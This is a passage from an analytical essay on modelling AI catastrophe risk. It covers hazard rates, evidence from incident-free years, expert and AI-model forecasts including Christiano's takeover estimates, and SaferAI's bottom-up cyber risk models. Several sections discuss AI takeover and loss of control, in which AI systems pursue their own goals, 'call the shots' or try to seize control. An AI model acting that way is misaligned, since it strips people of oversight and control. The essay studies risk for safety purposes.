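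The modeller also has to decide when the danger ends in the compound risk model. If it ended in year 12 of the worked example, the total risk would be 4.7 percent. A modeller who thought it equally likely to end in year 12 or year 20 would average the two cases and get 10.2 percent. This averaging moves the total further from the baseline than shifting the capability midpoint by four years does.

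A companion essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, instead kept the chain of steps and looked at how widely opinions varied on each one. Multiplying the average answers of its 42 respondents gave a risk of 18.7 percent. Simulating the spread of opinion gave a best estimate of 1.6 percent, and the essay argued that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

A two-step chain shows how the figures can be so far apart. If each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent, the four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their median is 9 percent, because a single low number makes the product low. Their average is 25 percent, which equals the product of the two steps' average probabilities.

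Someone who is unsure which combination of opinions is correct should use the average risk across them, as in the λmax example. Independent uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower that average. The essay was right that most combinations imply a low risk, but the 1.6 percent is closer to the risk from a typical combination than to the chance of catastrophe.

The direction of this effect also depends on the model's structure. If humanity survives only when several safeguards all work, the same arithmetic applies to the chance of survival. Suppose there are two safeguards, each equally likely to have a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of working. The median chance of catastrophe is then 91 percent, and the average is 75 percent. So whether the median looks reassuring can depend on whether the modeller treats catastrophe or survival as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold at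 once.

Monte Carlo simulation can include structural uncertainty if the modeller draws the formula at random as well as the parameters. This covers only formulas someone has thought of, and some kinds of model can't represent important possibilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as a diagram of linked probabilities, can't contain feedback loops. They also note that most current risk models describe a single moment, with a fixed attacker and a fixed defender, although both would adapt.

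They recommend paying attention to where different models disagree, because the disagreement identifies the assumptions that matter most.

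## What evidence could replace judgment in setting the parameters?

A modeller can use METR's time horizons to estimate how fast capability grows, and business surveys to estimate how many firms use AI. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the hazard scale, λmax, because the catastrophe it describes has never happened. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about λmax, and forecasts replace the modeller's judgment with the forecasters'. Models that break the risk into smaller steps can use real data, but so far they have done so mainly for cybercrime, where AI adds to harm that was already common.

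### What a quiet record can show

Suppose the worked example is right about everything except λmax, which is either 0.04 or 0.4 a year. The 20-year risk is then about 16 percent with the lower value and 82 percent with the higher one. If three years pass without a catastrophe, the modeller can calculate how likely those catastrophe-free years were under each value.

The area under the curve of C · D over those three years is 0.0201, and mitigation removes half of the hazard. The two cumulative hazards are

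H = 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.0201 = 0.0004

H = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.0201 = 0.0040

The chance of three quiet years is e^(−H), which is 99.96 percent with the lower λmax and 99.60 percent with the higher one. The likelihood ratio of the higher value to the lower is therefore 0.996. A modeller who initially thought the two values equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 49.9 percent.

| Quiet years | Chance if λmax = 0.04 | Chance if λmax = 0.4 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher value, starting from 50% |
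|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 0.996 | 49.9% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 89.0% | 0.90 | 47% |
| 12 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 0.65 | 39% |
| 20 | 84.3% | 18.0% | 0.21 | 18% |

The early years provide little evidence about λmax because most of the danger comes later. In year 3, capability is at 8 percent of its ceiling and adoption at 26 percent, so the hazard is at 2 percent of its full level. The first three years amount to about one week of exposure at full capability and full adoption. If they were quiet, they would rule out only values of λmax above roughly 300 a year at 95 percent confidence, whereas twenty quiet years would rule out values above 0.7.

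The record may become useful only when it is too late to act on it. After 12 years, the likelihood ratio has fallen to 0.65, but if the higher value is correct, the chance of a catastrophe by then was 38 percent.

A lack of incidents is better evidence about a danger that has existed for a long time than about a new one. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. But that limit applies to the attackers and tools of those years, and an AI model that helps more people make pathogens could raise the risk above it.

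### Can smaller accidents stand in for large ones?

Forecasters normally prove themselves by making precise predictions with a deadline and waiting to see whether they come true. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that this doesn't work well when the prediction is that everyone will die. He suggests that we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, which we can observe.

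The Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey shows how much sooner such evidence could arrive. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that the survey's milder event, such as an accident that kills 50 people, would occur by 2050. If such an event does occur, the experts gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives a rough probability of 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035.

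If the true hazard of such accidents were twice what these figures imply, the chance of reaching the end of 2035 without one would be 48 percent instead of 69 percent, a likelihood ratio of 0.69. Reaching that date without an accident would be far stronger evidence than the three quiet years in the worked example, even though the two hypotheses here differ by a factor of two instead of ten.

Estimating the risk of the larger event from the smaller one is difficult. The experts most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A count of such incidents would help a modeller estimate the danger from infrastructure that relies on AI, but it would help much less in estimating whether a far more capable system would try to take control. The incidents might even lower the later risk, since some of the experts expected warning events to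 lead to protective rules before anything worse happened.

### Turning forecasts into hazard rates

Without a record of catastrophes, modellers can start from what forecasters believe. If the cumulative probability is P₁ at date t₁ and P₂ at a later date t₂, the average hazard between the dates is

λ = [ln(1 − P₁) − ln(1 − P₂)] / (t₂ − t₁)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' forecasts without any assumption about the speed of AI progress. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. These probabilities convert to cumulative hazards of 0.0030 and 0.0202, so the average hazard between 2030 and 2050 is 0.00086 a year, or about 0.09 percent.

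If "2 percent" could mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, rounding alone means the hazard could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.11 percent a year.

The same forecast can set λmax. For the worked example to give a 2 percent risk over 20 years, λmax would have to be 0.0047 a year, about an eighth of the value used. But this assumes the experts had curves like the example's in mind for capability, adoption and mitigation. If they expected safety work to remove 90 percent of the hazard instead of half, their forecast would imply a λmax of 0.024 a year.

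### Christiano's 10 percent and coin flip

Some individual forecasts imply rates more than a hundred times higher. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave several such forecasts in November 2026. He was speaking as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

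The best-known figures are a 10 percent risk of an AI takeover within one year and a risk of about 50 percent within three. These correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.105 and 0.693. The difference, 0.588, is the hazard over the second and third years, an average of 0.29 a year, which is nearly three times the first year's rate.

However, this calculation mixes an overall estimate with one that assumes development continues as rapidly as possible. The one-year figure is Christiano's overall estimate, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which he gave in an interview by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk at "significantly more than" 10 percent if developers moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. The three-year figure comes from a lecture in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development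 continues as rapidly as possible.

On a full-speed path, then, the risk in the first year must be more than 10 percent, which leaves less for the other two years. If the first-year risk is 15 percent, the later hazard is 27 percent a year. If it is 21 percent, the hazard is about the same in all three years, and if it is higher, the hazard falls after the first year. So 29 percent a year is an upper limit on the later hazard, and these numbers don't determine whether the danger rises. Christiano said in the lecture that much of the risk is "further out", which suggests that he expects it to rise.

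Christiano's figures and those from the expert survey also refer to different events, so they aren't directly comparable. The survey asked only about mass death. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and people who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition also covers a takeover without deaths.

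Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes a third figure, "maybe 20 percent" within a year. It covers any problem with misaligned AI that stops people from living normally, including collateral damage. This is broader than a takeover, so the higher figure is consistent with the 10 percent for takeover. Wilkins also applies the coin-flip estimate to "the next year or so" instead of three years, which would give an average hazard of 69 percent a year instead of 23.

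Christiano's forecasts also contain a rough version of the compound model. He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, a total risk above 10 percent means that more than 30 percent of the cases where superintelligence arrives within the year end in a takeover. The recent evidence he cites, such as hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, is a reason to expect high capability sooner, but it hardly bears on how dangerous that capability would be.

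### AI systems as forecasters

Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has also asked AI systems for their estimates. Its dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), uses four leading models, chosen by their scores on a general index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of the four.

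At launch, AIRO put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the population at 0.01 percent within 12 months, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The table converts these and the experts' estimates into average hazards per year.

| Forecast | Up to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, assuming slow AI progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
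| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| AIRO | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

AIRO's hazard rises much more steeply than the experts' nearly flat one, from 0.01 percent a year to an average nearly 30 times as high between 2031 and 2050. The steeper path better fits a model in which danger grows with capability. That average is also higher than the 0.21 percent a year that the experts' forecasts imply under rapid progress.

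The models' forecasts also differ from one another. For 2050, they range from 1.5 percent (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Harford gives AIRO's 2050 figure as less than 5 percent, perhaps because he looked at a different weekly run.

AIRO also estimates how the risk changes with capability, which a compound model needs. Each model forecasts the top score on Epoch AI's index six months ahead. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. This raised the risk forecast for 2030 from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent, a factor of 1.42. For a given capability index, a modeller could choose the exponent on C to match that increase.

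The case for trusting these forecasts is their record on other questions. In July 2026, an AI model matched the accuracy of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, on the institute's benchmark. But that benchmark can only score questions with known answers, and skill at those may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. The usual squared-error score gives 0 for a perfect forecast. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 0.01 percent scores 0.00000001 and one of 1 percent scores 0.0001. Both scores are nearly perfect, though the second forecast is 100 times as high as the first.

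The AI forecasts may not be independent evidence either. The four models were trained on much of the same text, and when they search the web they can find the expert surveys and news reports about Christiano. If AIRO and the experts converged, it might only be because the models' forecasts drew on the experts' published estimates.

Forecasts of high near-term risk are the easiest to test. Suppose development continues at full speed for three years without a takeover. Christiano's coin flip gave that outcome a 50 percent chance, while AIRO's hazards, if they also applied to a takeover, would give it about 99.7 percent. The likelihood ratio of 0.5 would halve the odds in favour of the coin flip over AIRO's hazards. The test would not apply if developers slowed down.

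### Building an estimate from the bottom up

Instead of asking anyone for the total risk, a modeller can break the harm into parts and look for evidence on each. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, built the nine cyberattack models mentioned earlier in this way. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same structure to compare the danger levels at which AI companies promise extra safeguards. For each type of attack j, the expected harm in a year is

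E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

In this equation, H stands for harm, not cumulative hazard. N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. AI's contribution is the harm with AI minus the harm without it.

For example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so AI adds $125 million.

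N × P is the hazard rate of successful attacks, but expected harm alone doesn't determine the hazard of a catastrophe. An extra $125 million a year in expected harm could come from 25 more ordinary attacks or from a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $125 billion disaster. To use such a model for catastrophic risk, we would also need to know how harm varies among successful attacks, especially the most harmful ones, where there are few cases to study.

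SaferAI sets its parameters by first estimating each part of its risk model without AI, then estimating how AI of a given ability would change it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the second step is necessary because a test score measures a source of risk and is an input to a risk model, not its output.

SaferAI makes the link through expert judgment. For one type of ransomware attack on small businesses, nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how likely an attacker was to complete a given step with help from an AI that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. They then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. This scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so SaferAI used AI models to make the estimates for the others. On the scenario that both assessed, the AI models' probabilities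 were similar to the specialists', but their estimates of the number of attackers and the damage were lower.

### How much of this is data?

The best evidence is about harm without AI. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate, based on victim surveys and security spending, that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Americans reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so a model based on reported losses alone would start from a baseline about 30 times lower.

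There is less evidence about what AI adds. Researchers have tested AI agents on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, but success there does not show that the agents would succeed against a real company with staff who respond. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their attack volumes, success probabilities and release-condition effects as illustrative assumptions. The release-condition effect is a multiplier for how widely and freely people can use a model. It equals 1 for public access through the developer's servers, is lower for restricted access and can be higher if anyone can download the model. It plays a similar role to the adoption level, and Anterola and colleagues consider the evidence for it the weakest.

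Better data could replace some of these assumptions. An auditor could measure mitigation directly, which a forecast of total risk can't do, by running the same attack tests with and without a safeguard. If the safeguard cut the attacks' success rate from 4 to 1 percent, M would be 0.75 for that kind of attack, at least until attackers learned to get around it.

Researchers can also check a model's predictions of yearly damage against real figures. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise when damage has not changed, which would prompt a review. SaferAI has not yet compared its cyber models with real incidents, and the method is less trustworthy until someone does.

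Anterola and colleagues find too little evidence to set any minimum threshold for biological weapons. The equation is still useful in this case because it shows which measurements are missing.

### Are many small estimates better than one large one?

Breaking a risk into parts does not necessarily make the total more accurate. In an online discussion of SaferAI's method, one critic argued that specialists who know an AI model well would estimate the damage it will cause better if asked for it directly, because they could allow for effects that a fixed chain of steps leaves out. For instance, if AI made attacks more profitable, far more people might attempt them, while rising losses would push companies to spend more on defence.

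The researchers replied that specialists find narrow questions easier, and that people asked about the total may each be imagining a different scenario. They cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which detailed questions produced better estimates, but conceded that the findings might not apply to AI. They accepted that any gain in accuracy might be lost when the parts are combined. If an expert panel overestimates each of five steps by a fifth, the product of its estimates is about two and a half times the true value.

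The critic also objected to treating agreement on the narrow questions as an advantage. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the modeller's choice of structure hides that disagreement.

That objection is persuasive about the total, but a breakdown can be useful even when its total is wrong, because it shows which parts matter most. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first detailed risk study of nuclear reactors in 1975 and partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with seemingly minor failures.

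Cybercrime would be a good area for settling whether direct or step-by-step estimates are more accurate. Researchers could ask one group of specialists to estimate next year's ransomware losses and another to estimate the steps that lead to them, then see which came closer to the actual losses. SaferAI's researchers say they want to try both approaches and use the direct estimates to check the step-by-step ones.

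### Why the cyber results don't carry over to loss of control

Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but SaferAI's researchers have since said that they are taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control. Anterola and colleagues don't estimate the expected harm from loss of control either. They propose a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because such automation could make loss of control more likely, but they base the threshold on whether AI progress has sped up. It could show when C(t) has started to grow faster, but it doesn't include an estimate of λmax.

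One reason is that loss of control has no baseline. Cybercriminals caused great damage before they had AI, so a modeller can start from that record and estimate how much AI adds. Without advanced AI, the hazard of an AI takeover is zero, so a modeller can't estimate it by multiplying a baseline by some factor.

Attempts are also hard to count. Attackers are separate people who succeed or fail more or less independently, but copies of an AI model share the same training and probably the same flaws. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies and each has a 0.1 percent chance of trying to seize control. The chance that at least one tries is 63 percent if the copies behave independently, but only 0.1 percent if they share a single flaw, so that either all of them try or none does. The results differ by a factor of more than 600 for the same N and P.

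The steps in a takeover are uncertain too. SaferAI builds its scenarios from security researchers' catalogue of the methods that real attackers use. No one can make a similar catalogue for takeovers, because there is no record of successful ones. Laboratory tests can measure some of the abilities a takeover might need, but Touzet and colleagues doubt that such observations can settle how a system will behave outside the laboratory.

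They point out that for some unacceptable failures, regulators in industries such as nuclear power and aviation require guarantees based on how the system works, in addition to probabilities. Such a guarantee could justify setting M close to 1 for a particular pathway, even without an accident record. AI developers can't yet provide one because they train their models instead of designing each part, and they have no complete account of how the trained models work.
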